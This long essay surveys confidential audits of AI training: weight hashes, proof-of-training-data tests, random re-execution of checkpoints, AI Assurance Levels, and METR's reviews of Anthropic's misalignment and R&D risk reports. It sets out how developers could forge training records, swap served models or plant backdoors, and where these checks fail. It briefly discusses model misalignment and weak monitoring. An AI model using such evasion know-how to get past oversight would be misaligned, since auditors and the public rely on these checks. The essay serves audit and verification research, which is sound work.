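# Confidential third-party audits of AI training: certifying a model's weights and checking that they are the ones served

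## What it means to certify a set of weights

In a confidential audit of AI training, a company that keeps its AI model secret (the developer) lets an outsider (the auditor) examine the model and how it was made. The auditor, which may be a private firm or a government regulator, then signs a public statement of its findings, called a certificate. Without one, customers and regulators mostly rely on the developer's reputation, as Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud observed in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023).

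A language model produces text by doing arithmetic with a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The weights are stored in files, and together with a much shorter piece of code they determine the model's outputs. Training starts from random numbers and feeds the model data in batches. After each batch, the training code computes a small change to each weight that would have improved the model's predictions, then applies it. A large run repeats this step thousands or millions of times, on hundreds or thousands of chips, for weeks or months. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The training record consists of the checkpoints, the data in the order it was used, the code, the settings and the random seeds (the values that start the random number generators).

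Auditors care about that record because nobody can work out what a model will do by reading its billions of learned numbers, the way an engineer can by reading a program's source code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) treats this unreadability as the basic difference between model weights and every other file in an AI system.

To refer to a secret file in public, the two parties use a hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, a change to a single bit gives a completely different one, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a file today and reveal the file to an auditor next year, and the auditor can confirm that nobody has altered it. A published value that pins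 down secret data in this way is a commitment. (A careful developer mixes a secret random number into the data before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider who guessed the contents could hash the guess and compare.)

The certificate identifies the weights by their hash, so it covers one exact set of numbers. If the developer trains the model for one more step, the hash changes and the certificate no longer applies.

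### The four claims

A full certificate joins four claims:

1. The code and data that the developer showed the auditor are the ones it used.
2. Running that code on that data produced these weights.
3. These weights have the stated properties, such as a score below some limit on a test of dangerous knowledge.
4. The weights that answer users' requests are these weights.

Any one of these claims can be false while the others are true. A developer may describe its training honestly and still have broken a rule, or pass every test and then serve a different model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper on how states could check each other's compliance, similarly distinguishes checking that a declaration is accurate from checking that the declared model, data and code meet the rules. It also separates checks on the accuracy of declarations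 about training from those about inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. The paper points out that a rational cheat will cheat where detection is least likely, so a scheme is about as strong as its weakest part. If an auditor would catch 99 percent of forged training histories but only 10 percent of swapped models, a rational cheat would swap the model and be caught about 10 percent of the time.

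The certificate does not cover any other model the developer may have trained in secret. Ruling out such a model would also require accounting for the developer's chips.

### One audit from commitment to answer

Suppose a developer, Alder, wants to sell a model to hospitals. The regulator forbids training on the gene sequences of dangerous viruses, and an auditor, Marsh, is to certify that Alder complied. Alder plans to train in 1,000 segments and save a checkpoint after each.

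Before the run, Alder hashes every document in its dataset, combines the hashes into a single hash, and sends it to Marsh. Developers seldom know their final training procedure until they have tried several, so *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying training runs, fixes only the dataset and the required performance in advance. After exploring, the developer commits to one candidate procedure at a time.

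Alder could lie at this stage by leaving the virus sequences out of the dataset it commits to and training on them anyway. The commitment only stops Alder from changing its account later, so it does not prevent this. Alder could also list safety examples that it never used.

Then comes the run. Choi and colleagues would have Alder compute its random seed from the data, as

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r),

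where H is the hash function, d₁ to dₙ are the documents and r is a random number that Alder picks, so that it can run several experiments on the same data. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order in which the model meets the documents. Some such rule is necessary because forging a record is otherwise trivial: Alder could take its finished weights and declare that training had started there. Under the rule, changing one bit of one document reshuffles the entire order, which makes it very hard to fit a clean dataset to finished weights after the fact. Choi and colleagues call this requirement uniqueness. They pair it with faithfulness, meaning that the auditor can detect checkpoints that the declared training could not have produced.

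Alder now gives Marsh the training record and the hash of the final weights. Alder might falsify the record by inventing checkpoints, or by joining the start of one run to the end of another and leaving out the data behind the second run's early stages. *SciCheck* also covers cases where the developer sabotages an otherwise normal run, for instance by flipping the sign of the updates so that they push the weights the wrong way, or skips the training altogether.

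Marsh next tests the weights. Alder could have cheated by training on the test questions or by planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs its author chose. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the security company Mithril, names both dangers as reasons to want a proven training history. If Marsh knows which data Alder used, it can search them for its own questions. A backdoor is harder to find this way, since a few innocent-looking documents may be enough to plant one.

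Marsh signs the certificate, and a month later a hospital pharmacist asks the model about a drug interaction. The pharmacist cannot compute the hash of a file on Alder's servers from the text of the answer, so Alder could be running a cheaper model, or one that never passed the tests. This practice is called model substitution. Customers sometimes notice a change without learning its cause. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84 to 51 percent in three months, with no public changelog and no way to select the older version. New weights could explain such a fall, but so could a new instruction or filter used with the old ones.

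### Why retraining and comparing hashes fails

Ordinary software once had much the same problem. Programmers publish source code that people can read, but users run a compiled program that they cannot, and an attacker who controls the compiling machine can alter the program without changing the source. Reproducible builds address this. Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if any party with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. Anyone can then compile the source and compare the result's hash with that of the distributed program. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* explains that when several outsiders get the same result, any copy that differs is suspect.

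Reproducible builds work at scale, though not for every package. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) reports rebuilding years of packages from Nix, a large software collection, and getting identical bits for 69 to 91 percent of them, depending on the year. About 15 percent of the failures had a harmless cause, a build date written into the file. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that the release team of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, had begun in May 2026 to block new packages that nobody can reproduce. Gevers allowed for exceptions in a follow-up message, *Re: bits from the release team* (2026), and added that what matters to users is whether the programs they themselves run can be reproduced, which is the fourth claim applied to software.

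Suppose Marsh now tries the same with Alder's model. It retrains from the same code and data and gets a different hash. Marsh learns nothing from the mismatch, because it would have occurred even if Alder were honest. Chips round the results of their arithmetic and do not always add numbers in the same order, and these tiny differences compound over the run. A match would be strong evidence, but Marsh should not expect one unless Alder has engineered its training to be bitwise reproducible. Retraining would also be too expensive to do routinely. Choi and colleagues estimate that a government that re-ran every training run would spend as much on computing as all the developers together.

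Publishing the code and data does not fill this gap by itself. Aguirre and Millet argue that outsiders still cannot tie a particular set of weights to what was released. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that trust shifts from the file to whoever vouches for the process, and that an attacker who controls the training machines can obtain valid paperwork for poisoned weights. They would first make steps such as data preparation give identical results every time, so that hashes can check those steps and other methods are needed only for the training itself.

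### What each side needs to keep secret

Anyone can download the source of a Debian package and rebuild it, but Alder will not give its data to everyone who asks, and some of its reasons are good. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes them. The most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and a thief who copies the weights has the product. Stolen weights are also a security risk. Training methods and model designs are trade secrets because they save so much money. The paper cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months. The data may have been expensive to collect and may include personal information that privacy law forbids the developer to share. Some developers also have a less respectable motive, since secrecy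 about data makes copyright claims harder to bring, and what they want to hide may be exactly what an auditor is there to examine.

Marsh also has secrets, especially its test questions. If Alder sees them, it can train on them, and questions about weapons or hacking may be dangerous in themselves. The scoring method can be just as important to keep secret. Volkswagen knew the American emissions test in enough detail to make its cars detect it from the steering wheel and the speed, and run their full emission controls only during the test. Bucknall and colleagues note that an AI developer would not even need detection software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

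These needs conflict because Alder wants to watch Marsh work, to be sure that nobody copies the weights, but would then see the questions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who sees both sides' secrets, if the two can agree on one. Choi and colleagues suggest that Marsh might receive only hashes, while the files go to an isolated computer cluster that both parties trust. Baker and colleagues add that if such a cluster can release only a very small result, such as "pass" or "fail", little else can leak.

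### Cheats who do not want to be caught

Marsh cannot check everything, so the audit depends on what kind of opponent Alder is. Cryptographers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest party, which follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, or a malicious party, which may do anything at all. In 2007, Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* introduced a type in between. A covert adversary is willing to cheat only if it is unlikely to be caught, because being caught would embarrass it and damage its reputation. Aumann and Lindell had businesses, governments and other institutions in mind. Under their definition, any attempt to cheat must be detected with at least some probability ε, called the deterrence factor, which the designers can set to suit the case.

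*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) applied the idea to AI developers, both under domestic regulators and treaties between states. Under its scheme, as in a financial audit, refusing to cooperate would count as a sign of guilt.

The required probability of detection depends on the stakes. If Alder would gain G by cheating, but would lose that gain and a further L if caught, then cheating has an expected loss once the probability of detection exceeds G / (G + L). When L is nine times G, any probability above 10% is enough.

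Spot checks can give such odds with little computation. If Alder falsified *a* of its *m* segments and Marsh re-runs *v* of them at random, Alder goes undetected with probability of about (1 − *a*/*m*)ᵛ. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) works through an example with 100 of 1,000 segments false and 10 checked, where Marsh catches the lie about 65 percent of the time. Checking 30 raises this to about 96 percent. For this to work, Alder must commit to its record before it knows which segments Marsh will pick.

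The checks are much less likely to catch small lies. If Alder falsified a single segment, 10 checks would find it one time in a hundred. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) gives a similar case in which the cheating goes undetected about 90 percent of the time, but notes that so few false segments can hold only a little poisoned data, which may not be enough for the attack to work. I would not rely on that limit to prevent backdoors, which Choi and colleagues concede their own checks cannot detect.

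Deterrence can also fail, as Aumann and Lindell acknowledge, because a cheat who accepts the risk of being caught may succeed. A developer that expects one deception to settle a race may accept that risk, as may a state that no court can punish. Fear of exposure also deters cheating only if exposure is possible. In the basic model, the party that detects cheating cannot prove it to anyone else. *Calling Out Cheaters* provides protocols that give the honest party a proof it can publish. Marsh, bound to keep Alder's data secret, would need a similar proof if Alder denied cheating.

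There are five competing views on what should back a certificate. Some would rely on an auditing institution with inside access and something to lose if it signs falsely. Supporters of re-execution want the auditor to rerun parts of the recorded training and check whether the results agree. Supporters of attestation would have the chips issue signed statements of which software and files they loaded. Cryptographers propose zero-knowledge proofs, which would establish mathematically that the developer trained as declared while revealing nothing else about the data. Advocates of publication want the developer to release its weights, code and data so that anyone can examine them instead of relying on a private sign-off.

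## Trusting an accountable auditor with inside access

Companies already share secrets with outsiders when they have good reason to. Accountants go through their books, prospective buyers study their trade secrets before a merger, and security testers look for ways into their networks, all under contracts that forbid them to pass on what they learn. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes similar scrutiny for the leading AI developers. The auditors would examine confidential material, publish their conclusions and answer to an oversight body that could withdraw their accreditation.

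The case for this approach rests largely on risks that a hash cannot cover. Even if Marsh could prove that Alder's certified weights came from the declared data, Alder might still be running a riskier model for its own staff or for one large customer. It might also change the product without changing the weights, by giving the certified model a new tool or loosening a filter. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat window may still help cause harm when other software strings many of its actions together. Thieves who copy the weights can run them without filters.

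Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to judge a whole company by one part of it in any of these ways, and conclude that auditors should examine the company as a whole. Unlike software that checks a single training record, an auditor who can interview staff, read the records of release decisions and ask what else is running on the chips has some chance of finding Alder's second model.

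People can also recognise a weak argument. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, reviewed a claim by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised the sample size and the wording of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. The survey would have had the same flaws even if every file behind Anthropic's report was authentic.

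A company can deceive an auditor who works from documents and interviews, because it supplies both and can lie in both. Brundage and colleagues accept this weakness and grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust.

### The AI Assurance Levels

They propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can catch |
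|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | The model's answers over a few weeks, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Most of what the company states, including its account of training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents |
| AAL-2, moderate | Over several months: part of the model's internals, samples of training logs and data, records of chip use, staff in many departments | That the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice |
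| AAL-3, high | Over several years: all weights, the training data, detailed logs, internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuously: tamper-evident logs, signed reports from the hardware, surprise inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

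Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. If significant investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit about $1 million or more, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain. Even several million dollars a year is a small fraction of the cost of training a leading model, so expense is unlikely to keep a large developer at the lowest level.

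Alder's case shows how the levels differ. The regulator wants to know that Alder kept virus sequences out of the training data. At AAL-1, Marsh has only Alder's written word for that. Marsh can test whether the model knows too much about viruses, but a model may hide or lack an ability for reasons unrelated to its data. At AAL-2, Marsh repeats some of Alder's own tests to check the reported results, and reads samples of the data. The audit will miss any sequences outside those samples. Marsh also builds a statistical signature of the audited model and compares it with the one that Alder serves, which addresses the fourth claim in a certificate.

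AAL-3 is the first level at which Marsh gets the whole dataset, along with detailed logs that have cryptographic evidence of their origin. Brundage and colleagues mention "proof of training" as an example of such evidence. One of their sample conclusions for AAL-4 is very close to the certificate Alder needs: hardware reports and cryptographic logs confirm that a company complied with limits on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) for dangerous capabilities.

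The institutional and technical approaches overlap, although their supporters treat them as rivals. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits at AAL-1 and AAL-2 may find mistakes but are less likely to find fraud. Such audits suit a careless developer, but one who is what Aumann and Lindell call a covert adversary would have to be audited at AAL-3 or above, where the auditor relies on much the same technical mechanisms that the other camps propose. Those levels still need people to establish that the logs cover every chip, make unannounced visits to the data centre, and hear from employees who know about a hidden run. Brundage and colleagues would pay bounties to such employees.

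None of their sample conclusions identifies a specific weights file. At AAL-1 the auditor reports on tests of a system, at AAL-2 on whether the company followed its own release procedure, and at AAL-3 on whether any large training run went undisclosed. Marsh could add the hash of the tested weights to any of these with almost no extra work. The hash would identify which model the findings were about, though it would not make them more reliable.

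Brundage and colleagues would protect the company's secrets by having auditors work on its premises or on monitored devices, under non-disclosure agreements with penalties for leaks. Different auditors could see different parts of the business, so that no single auditor would see all of it. The company should not be able to watch the tests. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. This rule matters because a developer can always say that the file an auditor wants is too sensitive to show.

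### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 shows what inside access can achieve and how much of the result reaches the public. The work concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was released in August in a redacted public version. In the part on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic makes three linked claims: that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely to have escaped its notice, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if it had.

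METR's reviewers read the internal version and published their conclusions on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but their main reason differed from Anthropic's. They thought the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They had much less faith in the alignment training and the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have shown a higher risk if there had been one.

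Anthropic left certain examples out of the public version, and reading them changed the reviewers' view on one point. They now thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public report would have overestimated the monitoring and had no way to discover the mistake, which is a direct argument for inside access.

However, Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. They compared Anthropic's public account with its fuller private one, without the logs and records needed to check either. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers say that Anthropic's comments led to minor edits and changed none of their conclusions.

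METR had much more information for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

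The private version of the risk report again differed from the public one. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. Privately, as Brinsa recounts, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but it implied that the speed-up was further below two than Anthropic's estimate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had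 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate of the speed-up. Most of the team thought that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Readers can follow part of the reasoning, since a composite of benchmark scores was rising at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. But that figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how hard the tasks are assumed to be, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The team therefore also relied on other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

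Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that METR said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR did secure the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures show readers how much they must take on trust, which varies between reviews. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no additional redacted information was important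 to its conclusions. The October review was published without cuts. The November assessment, for which METR had seen the most sensitive material, was published without most of its best evidence. A developer's training metrics reveal more confidential information than its prose does, so auditors of training should expect the same problem.

Throughout, METR was judging Anthropic's practices and Anthropic's arguments about groups of models. It saw training metrics, but as evidence of how fast the company was progressing. To certify that one set of weights came from one declared run, METR would have needed the training record.

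### Evaluators who work inside the company

The October reviewers were engaged under older terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said Anthropic would adopt the arrangement without waiting for other companies.

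METR's access to Anthropic began on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces the access and says that the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish, but EconoTimes notes that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic considers "compute or training information" commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators might therefore learn exactly how Anthropic trained a model but be allowed to publish only that they were satisfied.

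A developer can prepare a tidy set of files for a three-week audit, but it would find it harder to keep up a false account for months in front of embedded evaluators who use the same internal tools as its staff and can informally question any of them. Six evaluators cannot watch everything at a large AI company, though, and they are likely to see more of what colleagues discuss openly than of a training run that a few engineers have agreed to hide.

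Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. Gyges doubts the group's independence and objects that it has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last point seems to me the hardest to answer, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. The comparison with banking will hold only if a law establishes the evaluators' role.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) similarly proposed that the law require large developers to engage an independent evaluator. The requirement would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The evaluator would receive the unredacted risk report, have access to the most capable models and be entitled to reasonable answers to its questions. It would publish a review covering,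 among other things, whether the redactions were appropriate. Confidentiality rules would stop it from revealing details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but it would otherwise be generally free to publish, including complaints about the developer's conduct during the review. Under one enforcement option, a government agency could seek fines or block further releases if the evaluator did not get enough time or access.

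That last provision would give an evaluator real leverage. But the list of guaranteed access does not mention training data or logs, so an evaluator given only what the framework promises could judge a company's reasoning and test its models but could not confirm what went into training them. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to publish a further proposal on embedded evaluators, covering who pays them, what access they need and how governments can protect their independence.

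### What governments have asked for

The most prominent federal arrangement in the United States is a promise that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) made in an accord with the White House in September 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on in early December for carrying it out. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

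The pledges are voluntary, and Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The dated commitments also set no minimum level of access. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for an AAL-1 audit of one product, or for something less. The value of the pledges will depend on the terms of these contracts, which the public may never see.

Illinois's SB 315 calls for annual independent audits. Yearly audits suit things that change slowly, such as who at a company may approve a release. Weights change much more often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about a model can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that major changes trigger a new review.

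Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has given the European Commission the legal power to evaluate general-purpose models. Unlike METR, the Commission does not need the developer's invitation, and Article 92 allows it to appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. It may request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that does not provide access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

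The Act's rules for high-risk systems come closer to the certificate that Alder wants. Some of these systems must pass an examination by an outside assessor (a "notified body"). Annex VII gives the assessor full access to the training, validation and testing data where its task requires this. The assessor can also obtain the trained model and its relevant parameters, which include the weights, but only if it gives reasons for the request and other reasonable ways of checking have proved insufficient. If the data fail the requirements, the developer must retrain the system before applying again. EU lawmakers have postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

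An assessor who is satisfied issues a certificate, which must contain the information needed to identify the system. A hash of the weights would work well, although the Act does not require one. The assessor has a right to see the training data and the weights, but seeing them does not establish that training on that data produced those weights. To check that, the assessor would have to repeat at least some of the training.

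## Checking a training record by re-running samples of it

Marsh can check a stretch of the training without relying on Alder's word by repeating it. Marsh loads a checkpoint from Alder's record, trains it on the documents that come next in the recorded order, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Supporters of re-execution would base the whole audit on these comparisons. They might use interviews and internal documents to decide which stretches to repeat, but not as evidence.

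The method goes back to Proof-of-Learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to settle disputes over who owns a model. Whoever trained the model can produce the checkpoints saved during training, which a thief who copied only the final weights would have to invent. A checker re-runs a few stretches of training between checkpoints to see whether the series is genuine. *SciCheck* recounts that later researchers found a forger could make records that pass this check with less computation than honest training takes.

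Choi and colleagues changed the question from who trained a model to what data it learned from, which requires a stricter test. A scheme for proving ownership works if forging a record costs more than training a model, because a thief would then be better off training one. But Alder might pay more than its original training bill for a clean record of a model it could not otherwise sell. Choi and colleagues therefore require a Proof-of-Training-Data to hold up against every forger with a feasible amount of computing power.

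Under the definition, Marsh's procedure must accept an honest record with probability at least 1 − δ₁ and reject, with probability at least 1 − δ₂, any record that names a different dataset from the one that produced the weights. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. Choi and colleagues do not prove that their tests meet this definition, and they call the tests an opening proposal.

### The tests

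The first test uses the random seed that Alder had to derive from the hashes of its data. Marsh recomputes the seed, generates the starting weights from it and compares them with the first checkpoint. The seed also determines which documents Alder must hold back from training, so Alder cannot pick a convenient set for later comparisons.

To defeat this test, Alder would need to find a clean dataset whose seed leads, through honest training, to the weights it already has. Choi and colleagues argue informally that the search would be hopeless. Swapping units within a layer of a neural network does not change what the network computes, so every trained model has an enormous number of equivalent versions with the same numbers in different positions. Training from a random start could end near any of them. The argument assumes these versions lie far apart, which is not true of every model. For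 example, the simplest linear models end up in nearly the same place wherever they start.

The second test is the re-run. Call the checkpoint at the start of a segment W₀, the recorded checkpoint at its end W₁, and Marsh's own result Ŵ. Honest results differ slightly because chips round differently, so Marsh computes

error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ / ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the straight-line distance between two sets of weights. The top line measures the disagreement, and the bottom line measures how far the weights moved during the segment. Without that division, a fixed tolerance would be too generous late in training, when the weights move less. An error near zero means that the two results agree. An error of 1 means that they are as far from each other as they are, on average, from the starting point. Marsh accepts the segment if the error is below a chosen limit.

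Re-running is expensive, so Choi and colleagues added a cheaper test that Marsh can apply to every segment. It relies on an effect that they believe nobody had documented before. Just after a model has trained on a passage, it predicts that passage unusually well, and the advantage fades as training continues. They measure the effect with the loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text:

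memorisation of a document = average loss on held-out documents − loss on that document.

In a genuine record, this value jumps at the first checkpoint after the document's segment. If Alder invented the checkpoint or trained on other documents, the jump is missing.

The same measurement gives an upper bound on how much of the declared data Alder skipped. By definition, a tenth of the documents that the model never trained on fall in the lowest tenth of jumps for such documents. If only 5 percent of a segment's declared documents fall in that range, Alder skipped at most about half of that segment, since skipping more would have put more than 5 percent there.

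### What the tests caught

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (weights), for 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published checkpoints of models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters from Pythia, an open model family whose makers released the exact order of the training data. The memorisation effect was stronger in larger models but weakened towards the end of training.

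They then simulated four kinds of false record:

- **Two runs joined together.** The distance between successive checkpoints jumped at the join. The later checkpoints also showed no memory of the data from before it.
- **Invented checkpoints.** A forger could make the average loss look perfectly smooth, but the memorisation jumps were missing. Testing 1 percent of the data was enough to show this.
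- **Declared data that the developer did not use.** The ceiling on skipped data separated honest segments from ones with as little as 5 percent missing. A high ceiling does not prove that anything is missing, so the auditor would re-run the segment to confirm it.
- **Undeclared data.** The memorisation test found nothing, since the auditor cannot test for documents it does not know about. When the extra data was in one segment, the weights moved unusually far there, and a re-run confirmed the discrepancy.

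The new tests took 1.3 percent as much computation as the training. The auditor measures the loss on four samples, each 1 percent of the data's size, and measuring a loss takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so the total is 4 × 1% × ⅓. Re-running one of the GPT-2 run's 18 segments, which this figure leaves out, would add another 5.6 percent.

That extra computation matters because Alder's regulator is worried about undeclared virus sequences, which the low-compute memorisation test cannot find. If Alder spread them evenly over the run, Marsh could not pick out suspicious segments by how far the weights moved either, and would have to re-run segments chosen at random.

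Choi and colleagues acknowledge that all their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. The tests could also miss small direct changes to the weights, and combining several kinds of falsification might defeat tests that catch each kind alone. The seed rule also fails for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because those attempts do not exist when training starts. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily to turn a raw language model into a product, so the rule would not cover an important part of how Alder's model acquires its behaviour.

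The auditor also needs chips that can reproduce a segment, and these may be hard to obtain if the developer uses chips of its own design. Choi and colleagues suggest that the auditor could instead ask the developer to repeat a segment and save checkpoints closer together. The auditor would then apply the tests to the shorter segments, repeating the process until a segment is short enough for the auditor to re-run.

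### How many segments to re-run

The approximate chance of missing every false segment, (1 − *a*/*m*)ᵛ, assumes that Marsh might draw the same segment twice. If all *v* segments are different, and *a* of the run's 1,000 are false, the exact chance is

C(1000 − *a*, *v*) / C(1000, *v*),

where C(*n*, *v*) is the number of ways to choose *v* items from *n*. With 50 false segments and 60 re-runs, this comes to about 4 percent (nearer 5 percent by the approximation). With 10 false segments, Marsh catches Alder about 46 percent of the time, and with one, 6 percent.

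Sixty segments are 6 percent of the run. If the training cost $50 million, re-running them would cost about $3 million, which is in the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for a year of their most thorough audits. Checking this many segments gives strong protection against widespread falsification. But a single falsified segment would have only a 6 percent chance of being caught, which would deter a developer only if its loss from being caught were nearly 16 times its potential gain.

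Shorter segments let an auditor find widespread lies by repeating less of the training. If Alder saved ten times as many checkpoints, 60 random re-runs would repeat only 0.6 percent of the training and still have about a 95 percent chance of catching a record that was 5 percent false. Shorter segments would not help catch a lie that fits inside one segment.

Segments that follow a false one can still pass a re-run. *REPLAYAUDIT* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that each later step can be a correct calculation from the altered weights. Marsh would re-run those steps, get the recorded result and find nothing wrong.

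*SciCheck* tested the predicted pass rates for forged runs on small models of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. With a tenth of the record fabricated and 10 segments re-run, at most 35 percent of forged runs were predicted to pass. Between 31 and 49 percent did, depending on the type of model. For the type with the highest rate, 22 of 45 forged runs passed, 21 of them because the random sample included no fabricated segments. When half the record was fabricated, no forged runs passed.

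These odds hold only if Alder has committed to the whole run before the first draw. *SciCheck* saves storage by drawing some segments after each pass through the data, but if the total number of draws is fixed, a developer can safely fabricate the rest of the run once the last draw has been made. The segments must also connect, or Alder could present honest segments from one run and submit the weights from another. Marsh can rule this out by comparing hashes to confirm that each segment starts with the weights that ended the previous one, and that the final hash is the one on the certificate.

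### Looking where the record seems odd

Random draws are poor at finding small lies, so Marsh might do better to re-run the steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues tested this for fine-tuning that a client pays an outside company to do. The company seals a record of each step, including the loss and the size of the change to the weights. The auditor ranks the steps by how unusual these figures are, uses most of its re-runs on the top 15 percent and draws the rest from the remaining steps.

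A demonstration used a 7-billion-parameter model and a record of 100 training steps that included three deliberately false entries. The auditor sampled ten steps and rejected the record at step 35, where it reported no change to the weights but the re-run gave a change of about 0.085. The audit took about 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training.

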